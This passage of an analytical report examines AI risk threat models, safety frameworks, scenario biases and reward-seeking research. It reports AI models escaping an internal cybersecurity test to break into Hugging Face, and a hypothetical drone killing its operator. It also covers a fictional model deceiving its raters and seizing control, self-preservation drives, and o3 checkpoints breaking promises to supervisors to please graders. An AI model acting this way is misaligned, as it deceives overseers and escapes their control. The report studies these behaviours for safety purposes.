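The scenarios of runaway AI research hardly changed between August and November, but the threshold rose fivefold, so the scenarios were evidently compatible with either number. A model that completed 20-hour research projects half the time would have reached the tier in August but not in November, unless it also more than doubled the speed of human researchers, which was enough in both versions. METR tightened the security requirement for this tier at the same time, so the change wasn't simply a relaxation.

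For chemical and biological weapons, METR bases its threshold on existing models instead of a number of hours. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution, because those models might have reached a similar tier. A model with test scores similar to theirs counts as having reached METR's tier unless better evidence shows otherwise. This is practical, but it makes the invented developer's threshold depend on three real companies' judgements about their own products.

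### Scenarios at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Of the twelve companies, only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or step-by-step routes to harm. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described the thresholds in more detail than the events behind them.

OpenAI's framework came closest to defining the harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but set no acceptable probability for it. One unusually specific threshold would be reached if AI produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI also divided the risk of autonomous AI into separate problems, such as AI copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests.

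Google DeepMind was the only company whose framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. It associated its thresholds with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither term. The framework outlined a scenario in which someone steals a model that is good at AI research and uses it to build more powerful ones. This scenario helped justify strong security. The thresholds for misaligned models were explicitly exploratory and had no criteria for acceptable risk. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still begins with identifying capability levels.

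Anthropic's May 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. For the models that needed the fullest testing, Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy and moved away from its unilateral commitments to pause. It now describes its threat models in risk reports. A company can revise these reports more easily than a policy, but it also has more chances to change the scenario and the conclusion together.

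The three companies organise their safety documents differently, which makes the scenarios hard to compare. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release, rather than by type of harm.

### How the companies scored on risk modelling

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Risk modelling accounts for a tenth of the total score. Of the risk modelling score, 40% depends on whether the company publishes a risk model for every danger it identifies. Another 40% depends on the method, including whether the company breaks each route to harm into measurable steps, uses its red teams' findings, and ranks scenarios by probability and severity. The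 remaining 20% is for checks by outsiders.

| Company | Published risk models | Method | Outside checks | Risk modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% |

The other seven companies scored between 4% and 15%. A company that matched the best result on every criterion would have scored 49%. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

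Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks. About a third of its score was for outside checks, and it earned that credit mainly by promising audits of its security, not of its threat models for weapons or automated research.

xAI is a useful warning against reading too much into the scores. Its five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon was the best published risk model of the twelve. But xAI got just 5% for its safeguards. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade overall. A company can describe a danger well and still not commit to doing much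 about it.

The evaluation has limits. It covers only what companies promise in their frameworks, so it can miss good work done in private and reward promises that companies don't keep. It also checks whether a process exists, not whether it works. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by several of the evaluators. The scores are most useful for showing what frameworks lack, because anyone can check whether a scenario is missing.

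### Putting probabilities on a scenario

The Code does call for one kind of forecast, an estimate of when a company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. METR's example has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. But a forecast that a model will be able to attack a power grid isn't an estimate of how likely an attack is.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is one of the best-known attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In his scenario, people build capable AI systems that plan ahead, some seek power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. He divided the scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

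| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
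| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. Analysts calculate the probability of a path through a nuclear event tree in the same way, but here every input is one person's judgement. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, so the steps don't have to be independent.

The total depends heavily on those judgements. It rises to about 8% if the first step is certain, and to about 16% if the third is also 80%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers who answered the same questions got results from far below 1% to above 50%. Splitting the scenario into steps made it easier to see where they disagreed, but their estimates remained far apart.

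The structure can also bias the result, because someone who is slightly too doubtful at each of the six steps will get a final estimate that is much too low. The 5% excludes catastrophes that happen by another route, so it isn't an estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI.

This calculation uses no test results, so a company couldn't get a capability threshold from it. The uplift model by Clymer and colleagues does use red-team results, but it still relies heavily on expert judgement. A developer could reasonably use either calculation to find out which assumptions matter most, but couldn't use either to determine whether a threshold should be eight hours or 40.

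### Scenarios that nobody listed

A company that builds its thresholds from a list of scenarios will have no threshold for a danger that isn't on the list. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because research on them often lacked "clear theoretical threat models". OpenAI would track a risk only if it was measurable and met other conditions. In both cases, a danger that people don't yet understand well gets no threshold, and so no test or safeguard.

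Companies also do little to look for such dangers. All twelve scored 10% or less on finding unknown risks before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has instead promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, and that Meta holds workshops where experts try to think of new catastrophic outcomes and scenarios.

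A threshold needs a concrete target because testers can't measure whether a model is dangerous in general. Most of the twelve companies used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. A company with a threshold like that can nearly always argue that its model is below it. Eight hours may be the wrong cutoff for METR's tier, but a developer that doesn't respond when its model reaches that tier has clearly broken a rule.

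Omitting an ability from the list matters more than omitting a scenario. METR's tier appears alongside a scenario about a power grid, but a model that reached it would trigger the same safeguards if criminals wanted to attack a hospital, so the hospital scenario doesn't need to be listed. If a model had an unlisted ability, no evaluation would be designed to detect it. The open-ended testing that the Code requires is the best protection against this, although it has no pass mark and finds only what the testers notice.

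Even when a threshold works, its safeguards may suit only the scenario they were designed for. METR's eight-hour cyberattack tier mainly protects against thieves and malicious customers, and its cyberattack tiers don't require a secure, isolated environment for internal use until a model reaches 40-hour challenges. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got out of an internal cybersecurity test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped this. METR's separate sabotage tier does require monitoring and limited permissions inside the company, but a developer would have needed to recognise that both tiers applied.

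### A US proposal to test hazard levels against incidents

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a US proposal with no named author, set out a different way to choose thresholds. Federal agencies, including NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, would define a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would follow the government's existing classifications of nuclear facilities and of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

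The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which they would have to test against real incidents. The proposal doesn't explain how, but one method would be to take a past incident, work out which level the model should have been assigned beforehand, and check whether the required safeguards would have prevented the harm. Testing METR's example against the break-in at Hugging Face would show that the eight-hour cyberattack tier lacked a rule about isolated testing. A company can run the same check on its own framework, but it has an interest in the result.

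Government examiners based inside the companies, like those at the fictional Unicorn AI, would have full access to models and facilities and could therefore learn about incidents that never became public. The proposal explicitly requires only defence contractors to disclose significant incidents, so evidence about other developers would come largely from the examiners.

Testing against incidents would also help much more with some hazards than others. The agencies would have recent cases of AI agents breaking into computer systems, but there is no known case of an AI model enabling a mass-casualty biological attack. They would still have to set the hazard level for biological attacks from scenarios and laboratory tests, with no incident to show whether it was too high.

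## Fiction and thought experiments in security policy

Under that proposal, agencies would have specialists to debate a scenario before it became a hazard level. Governments also take scenarios from films, novels and conference speeches, which specialists may not have checked. The best-documented case began on 4 June 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David.

### WarGames and NSDD-145

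In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games sets his modem to dial one telephone number after another until a computer answers. He reaches a machine at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, starts what he thinks is a game and almost causes a nuclear war.

According to *Dark Territory*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan interrupted a meeting on nuclear missiles four days after the screening to recount the plot to cabinet members and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first presidential directive on computer security.

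New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* ranks *WarGames* among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The policy did follow the film, but officials had known about the danger for years, so the timing doesn't show how much the film contributed.

Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, warned in April 1967 that once people could use a computer from unprotected places, a skilled outsider who got into one part of a network could roam through the rest. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked for a security check on databases that people with different clearances would share. According to an internal history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, a tester at a distant terminal seized control of the whole system. By January 1981 the Defense Department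 had a Computer Security Center. Vessey could answer Reagan within a week because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and already knew the answer.

The directive also had more ordinary origins. In January 1977, Scowcroft and Cannon's *Securing U.S. Telecommunications* reminded President Ford of his decision to move sensitive circuits from microwave links to cable, which Soviet spies would find harder to intercept. President Carter continued this work with a directive, PD-24. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting*, Carter's science adviser traced PD-24 to Soviet activities too.

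A White House working group met on 29 August 1983, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite PD-24. Its draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), covered computers as well as telephone and radio links. A CIA official who forwarded the draft noted that adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope.

These dates are consistent with the film having influenced the directive. Reagan's question could be why the group added computers, or why it met that summer at all. But the NSA's account doesn't mention the film. It attributes the directive to Soviet interception, poor security at the Moscow embassy, worries about computer break-ins and pressure from White House staff. It also cites the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, but Walker hadn't been caught when Reagan signed the directive, so this account isn't fully reliable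 about causes either.

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) names foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as the attackers, not curious teenagers like the one in the film. It also doesn't address the film's other warning, against letting a computer decide when to launch missiles. The film probably contributed by getting the president's attention, which Ware had not managed to do in 16 years.

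Ware had helped write the scenario, though. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked him. He told them some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames effect" for experts using films to get an issue onto the political agenda. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he says that many scientists advise on films to scare people into supporting a cause.

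Presidential attention got NSDD-145 signed, but Latham's draft gave the NSA authority over computer security standards, and members of Congress objected to a spy agency having that role outside national security. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave most of the civilian work to the agency now called NIST. Presidential attention also faded. Kaplan writes that when intrusions increased under President Clinton, senior officials who had forgotten NSDD-145, or had never heard of it, were shocked to learn how vulnerable the country was.

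Congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking, work that led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. They also had a real case to consider. A group of young hackers from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, had been breaking into computers, and Kalat, in *Nervous System*, credits them with prompting the hearings. His account opens at Los Alamos National Laboratory on 9 May 1983, more than three weeks before the film's release. The Associated Press (2015) describes the 414s' case as the first hacking case that the US government prosecuted. Because the film and the incident came in the same summer, nobody can say how Congress would have responded to either one alone.

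### Cyber-doom scenarios

The scenarios grew larger over the next 25 years. In *Cyber War* (2010), former White House security official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that blacks out more than 150 American cities, derails trains and sets refineries on fire, all within about 15 minutes.

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, examines *cyber-doom scenarios* in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*. These stories start with an attack on computers, move on to the failure of power, transport or banking, and end with severe economic losses or even the collapse of society. Lawson says that some advocates of cybersecurity use them out of frustration, because they think fear persuades people better than a discussion of strategy does.

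He objects mainly to the end of the story, in which society falls apart. An attack might well damage infrastructure, but research on wars and disasters gives little reason to expect a social collapse. Before the Second World War, some theorists of air power predicted that bombing cities would quickly break civilian morale. The bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people, but the societies kept functioning. Sociologists who study disasters find that mass panic is rare and that neighbours carry out much of the early rescue work. The cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 disrupted banks and government websites, but daily life went on.

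Lawson argues that cyber-doom scenarios encourage policies of control, militarisation and centralisation. He counts a White House "cybersecurity czar" and the military's Cyber Command among the results. Kaplan reports that Cyber Command's annual budget rose from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in its first three years. Lawson would base policy on resilience, decentralisation and self-organisation. In practice that might mean buying spare transformers and training local crews to run a grid by hand, which would be a good use of money if people usually cope well in disasters.

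His causal claim has the same weakness as the one about *WarGames*. Russia's suspected cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 came before the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, so officials may have been responding to those incidents rather than to the scenarios.

Later events mostly support Lawson on what follows an attack:

| Event | What failed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Staff restored supply within about six hours, partly by hand |
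| NotPetya, 2017 | Malware aimed at Ukraine spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage | Companies rebuilt their networks over days and weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The operator shut a pipeline that carried nearly half the US East Coast's fuel | The pipeline restarted after five days; drivers had emptied many petrol stations |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | A grid failure, with no cyberattack, blacked out almost both whole countries | Most supply was back by the next morning, with little disorder |

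None of these came close to social collapse. NotPetya weakens his case somewhat, because the damage spread far beyond the country its makers were attacking. The rush for petrol in 2021 was also behaviour that disaster researchers call uncommon.

The record provides little evidence about longer failures, because power or fuel came back within days each time. It also can't show what a major power would do in an all-out war with another. Human teams prepared the three attacks, and AI agents can now do much of that work faster, so the past is becoming a weaker guide to how many attacks could happen at once. Lawson's argument is strong against a scenario that ends in the fall of civilisation, but it barely applies to METR's grid attack scenario, which goes no further than a week without power and the cost of the damage.

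### The drone that killed its operator

The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) included a story from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations for the US Air Force.

In Hamilton's account, an AI-controlled drone was assigned to find and destroy missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result. When the operator refused permission, the drone treated him as an obstacle and attacked him. Hamilton added that when the trainers penalised the drone for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower he was using.

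The original write-up, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, called this "one simulated test". News organisations around the world reported that the Air Force had run it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He also said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The society added a correction to its article.

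After the correction, the story could no longer serve as evidence about an actual system. If it had described a test, other engineers could have asked how the drone earned its points, how many times the testers ran the simulation and how often the operator died. Because a thought experiment is an argument, readers can evaluate it by examining its assumptions. This one assumes that the drone earns points for destroying a missile site even when the operator has said no, that it can work out where the refusals come from, and that nothing prevents it from firing on its own side.

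The first assumption describes a design error. If only approved strikes earned points, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator, although it might gain by tricking him into approving strikes. Real systems have had errors of this kind. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Hamilton's story is therefore a reasonable warning about scoring rules. But the boat-racing example doesn't show that a drone would identify and kill the person supervising it, which was the part of the story that made headlines.

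### How imagining an event changes its apparent probability

Someone who has pictured the drone turning on its operator may still think it likely after reading the correction. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely. He found a similar effect when people imagined a college football team having a good or bad season. His explanation was that people judge probability partly by how easily an event comes to mind, and imagining an event makes it easier to recall.

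The effect can extend to what people do. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) described cable television to one group of homeowners and asked another to imagine themselves using it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and less likely when the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. If the same holds for technical risks, people who imagine them will overestimate the chance of a drone attacking its operator and underestimate the chance of a database being slowly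 corrupted.

Specialists make related mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

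| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Complete suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and complete suspension of relations | 0.47% |

The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. Rating a combination above one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The probability of both events is:

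*P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension | invasion)*

In a good story, an invasion makes a suspension of diplomatic relations likely, because breaking off relations is a natural response. But the invasion itself might have only a 1% chance. If a suspension would follow half the time, the probability of the whole story is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. People seem to judge how well the events fit together and give too little weight to how unlikely the first one is. Further details can make the story more convincing, even though they can't raise its probability.

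Telling a chain of events as a story can make it seem more likely than it is. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step calculation of the risk from AI can err in the other direction, because slightly too much doubt at each step compounds when the probabilities are multiplied.

The Istanbul result doesn't show which group was wrong. Analysts who saw only the plain question may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the longer question led people to consider a route they would have missed. Defenders of scenarios say this is their purpose. Neither event happened in 1983, but the estimates were so small that this is almost no evidence of which group was closer.

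Tversky and Kahneman also found that people commit the fallacy less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When people were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, about 65% gave the second a higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did. A risk assessor could likewise ask in how many of 1,000 similar deployments a scenario would occur.

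### Missing branches and crowded lists

A scenario can also distort judgement about what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw a diagram with three of the six main branches missing. These groups should have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only a few of them there.

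| Diagram | Failures assigned to "all other problems" | Failures that belonged there |
|---|---|---|
| All branches | 8 in 100 | – |
| Three branches missing | 14 in 100 | 47 in 100 |
| The other three missing | 23 in 100 | 61 in 100 |

The last column uses estimates from the group that saw every branch. Car mechanics also did the exercise, and they assigned only about half as many failures to the last category as they should have. The finding bears directly on the work of nuclear engineers, who used diagrams of this type to estimate accident frequencies. A reviewer can easily mistake a fault tree's short list for a complete one, and a line reading "other" at the bottom does little to prevent this.

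Adding more scenarios can also lead people to overestimate how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for several possible futures, including ones in which Quebec left Canada. After the exercise, the experts' forecasts were less accurate, and their probabilities added up to considerably more than 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen. Each future seemed more likely once an expert had worked out how it might come about.

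Scenario exercises most hurt the judgment of experts who drew on many different ideas, who were usually the better forecasters. Tetlock thought this was because they were more willing to take each story seriously. The exercises are supposed to make people more open-minded, which these experts perhaps needed less than most.

A simple precaution is to include a scenario in which little changes and make the probabilities of all the scenarios add up to 100%. This is harder for a company writing risk scenarios under the EU Code of Practice, because cyberattacks and harmful manipulation could both happen, so their probabilities need not add up to any particular total. If the company writes three detailed scenarios about cyberattacks and one sentence about manipulation, its staff will probably overrate the risk of cyberattacks relative to manipulation, and adding up the probabilities won't reveal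 the mistake.

### Science fiction and attitudes to autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, campaigners have been trying to ban *fully autonomous weapons*, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Critics complain that the campaigners' name for them, "killer robots", draws on fears from films such as *The Terminator*.

Young and Carpenter (2018) tested the influence of films about armed AI in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*. They surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, randomly varied whether the questions referred to science fiction, and asked which of these films people had seen.

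On average, the references made no difference to people's opinions. People who had seen more of the frightening films were more opposed to the weapons, and the references seemed to strengthen that link. But only the references were assigned at random. People who already distrust military technology may choose to watch different films, so the link doesn't show that the films caused the opposition.

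The null result is evidence against the idea that a campaign can change public opinion just by mentioning a famous robot. It is weaker evidence about the effects of long exposure, because reading a few words in a questionnaire is very little exposure compared with years of watching films, and the participants who saw no reference had grown up with the same films as those who did.

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who had no technical training. The students described good futures with AI much more vaguely than bad ones. Asked to imagine a bad future, about a third used a film as shorthand, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Most of the students thought milder versions of the films' problems could happen, but didn't treat the films as predictions. This looks like anchoring, since the students began with the film and scaled it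 down, but interviews can't show what they would have expected had they never heard of the films.

Reagan seems to have used *WarGames* in a similarly limited way. He took a question from the film and asked a general to answer it. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that the president had formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union well before he saw any film at Camp David. Weinberg was a loyal staff member, and he also thought the film had reinforced Reagan's commitment to ending the nuclear threat, but his account still fits the documents fairly well.

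### Fictional evidence and the defence of stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known argument against using films this way in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He argued that people who know *The Matrix* is fiction still discuss it as though it were a historical case and draw general lessons from it.

A historical case is evidence because it happened. Screenwriters choose events that make a good film, so a hundred films about robot rebellions are no better evidence than one of how often robots will rebel. Each film also depicts one possibility out of an enormous number, usually chosen without evidence for preferring it. People then argue about whether that possibility will come true, but seldom ask why they are discussing it.

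Rejecting the film doesn't solve this second problem. Someone who replies to *The Terminator* that machines won't hate people still assumes that hatred is the thing to worry about. Yudkowsky was more concerned about a machine that has no feelings towards people and harms them because they are in the way of its goal.

One argument for using fiction is that records contain only what has already happened. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 included a failure of imagination among its main findings and wanted the government to make imagination a routine part of its work. It reported that Richard Clarke, who had coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, knew about the danger of aircraft as weapons more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. In one of the novels, published in 1994, a pilot crashes an airliner into the US Capitol.

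Clancy's success is easy to overrate because nobody counts the thriller plots that never came true. Clarke's readiness to learn from fiction didn't always serve him well, since he later co-wrote the scenario of national collapse in 15 minutes. There was also a real precedent in December 1994, when hijackers seized an Air France plane, apparently intending to crash it in Paris.

The sociologist Lee Clarke had described some disaster plans as fantasy documents. In *Worst Cases* (2006), he argued for *possibilistic* thinking, which means considering what the worst outcome could be and how to prepare for it, as a supplement to estimating how likely it is. According to Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, this approach avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities but is open to many biases of its own.

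Writing a story can also reveal causal links, because the writer has to work out how one event leads to the next. The claim "hackers could start a war" leaves this out. Lasker and Parkes learned about officers leaving ports open because they needed a believable way to get their teenager into NORAD. *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the near future of AI, has to connect its events in the same way. This helps only if the writers care whether each step would work and have someone like Ware to tell them.

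Yudkowsky's objection and this defence are mostly compatible. A story can add a branch to a fault tree, but it can't establish that branch's probability. Vessey treated *WarGames* as a possible branch and had the scenario checked before anyone drafted a policy. The Air Force could also have checked Hamilton's story by running the simulation, which headlines wrongly reported it had already done.

For some hazards, investigators can eventually count the real threats instead of relying on fiction. Kirby says that the scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects hitting the Earth, wanted people to take the idea seriously. That same year, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and astronomers can now calculate the paths of nearly all of them. Asteroids are unusually easy to count because being observed doesn't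 change how they behave.

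## Whether threat models lag behind the systems they describe

AI systems change within months, and critics of scenario-based safety work say that many threat models still describe the systems of several years ago. Nearly every safety document is older than the newest AI model, though, so a threat model's age alone doesn't show that it is out of date.

### A test for anchoring

A critic who thinks a document is anchored to an outdated design should be able to do four things:

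1. Name the assumption precisely enough that it could be false. "The attacker types into the chat box" is specific enough, but "the authors don't understand modern AI" isn't.
2. Date the assumption, and check whether it was accurate at the time.
3. Show that systems have changed in a way that makes it false. A faster chatbot doesn't count, but a chatbot that opens attachments does.
4. Show that the document hasn't changed, counting any supplements and later guidelines.

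The second step is easy to skip, but an assumption that was wrong from the start doesn't show that anyone failed to keep up. A document that meets all four conditions is out of date, possibly because its authors fixed on an old example or because they haven't got round to revising it.

### Idealised agents and trained language models

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contain the best-known arguments about dangerous AI from the years before modern language models. Omohundro starts with a chess-playing robot. It can't win if somebody switches it off, so it would win more often if it prevented that. It would also win more often with more computers, and less often if its goal were changed. Omohundro concludes that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources,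 unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom adds that a highly capable system could have almost any final goal, including making paperclips.

The assumption to test is that a system has a fixed goal and takes whatever action best serves that goal. No general-purpose system worked this way in 2008, though chess programs came close within the game.

Developers then built a different kind of system, a language model that they first train to predict text. Next they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a *grader* (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. No programmer writes a goal into the model, and its behaviour can vary a lot with the wording of a request.

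Critics doubt that the older concepts fit. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current vocabulary for language models is probably holding back safety research, and that a better one would match how training works. He proposes describing a model as a set of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions and that particular situations can activate. He quotes the example of a robot with a pattern that makes it grab rubbish whenever rubbish appears in the middle of its view. The robot could clean a room without having a clean room as a goal, and so without any reason to resist being switched off.

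Defenders of the older argument reply that it applies to any system that chooses actions for their long-term consequences, regardless of its architecture or whether a programmer wrote the goal or training produced it. This is correct, but it makes the argument conditional. The argument therefore can't go out of date, but it doesn't establish whether a particular language model meets the condition.

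Some researchers revised the paperclip scenario so that the fictional system learns in roughly the way real models do. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks. Alex learns that misleading the people who rate it sometimes earns a better score than honesty, and it eventually takes control of the scoring.

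Real models can now provide evidence about part of Cotra's story. A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

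They ran this experiment on two *checkpoints*, saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also wrote documents about trivial preferences in coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training progressed. The results changed comparatively little when the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers. This suggests that the training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to whatever it had read.

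The later checkpoint behaves somewhat like an idealised agent, because its actions change with its information about what earns reward. But Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does on a certain range of tasks, not as a fixed trait. Their method also can't distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that treats it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Only evidence that a model treats approval as a means would come close to Omohundro's prediction. The checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used.

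*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect, though one course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

Other researchers have tried to work out when it would. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, for training that repeats each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

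*Change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward*

Suppose that half of a model's attempts involve working out what the grader rewards, and that these score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.6. The covariance between this behavior and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.7. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of about 0.07 in the share of attempts that involve the behavior, from 50% to 57%. After ten such rounds, the share would be about 95%. If both kinds of attempt scored the same, it wouldn't change.

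A trait can spread during training even if nobody meant to reward it. In one experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, rewards depended on a hidden measure of quality. A trait that correlated with that quality became more common, and a trait that correlated negatively became rarer. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader wants could help on every test, unlike a trick that works on only one.

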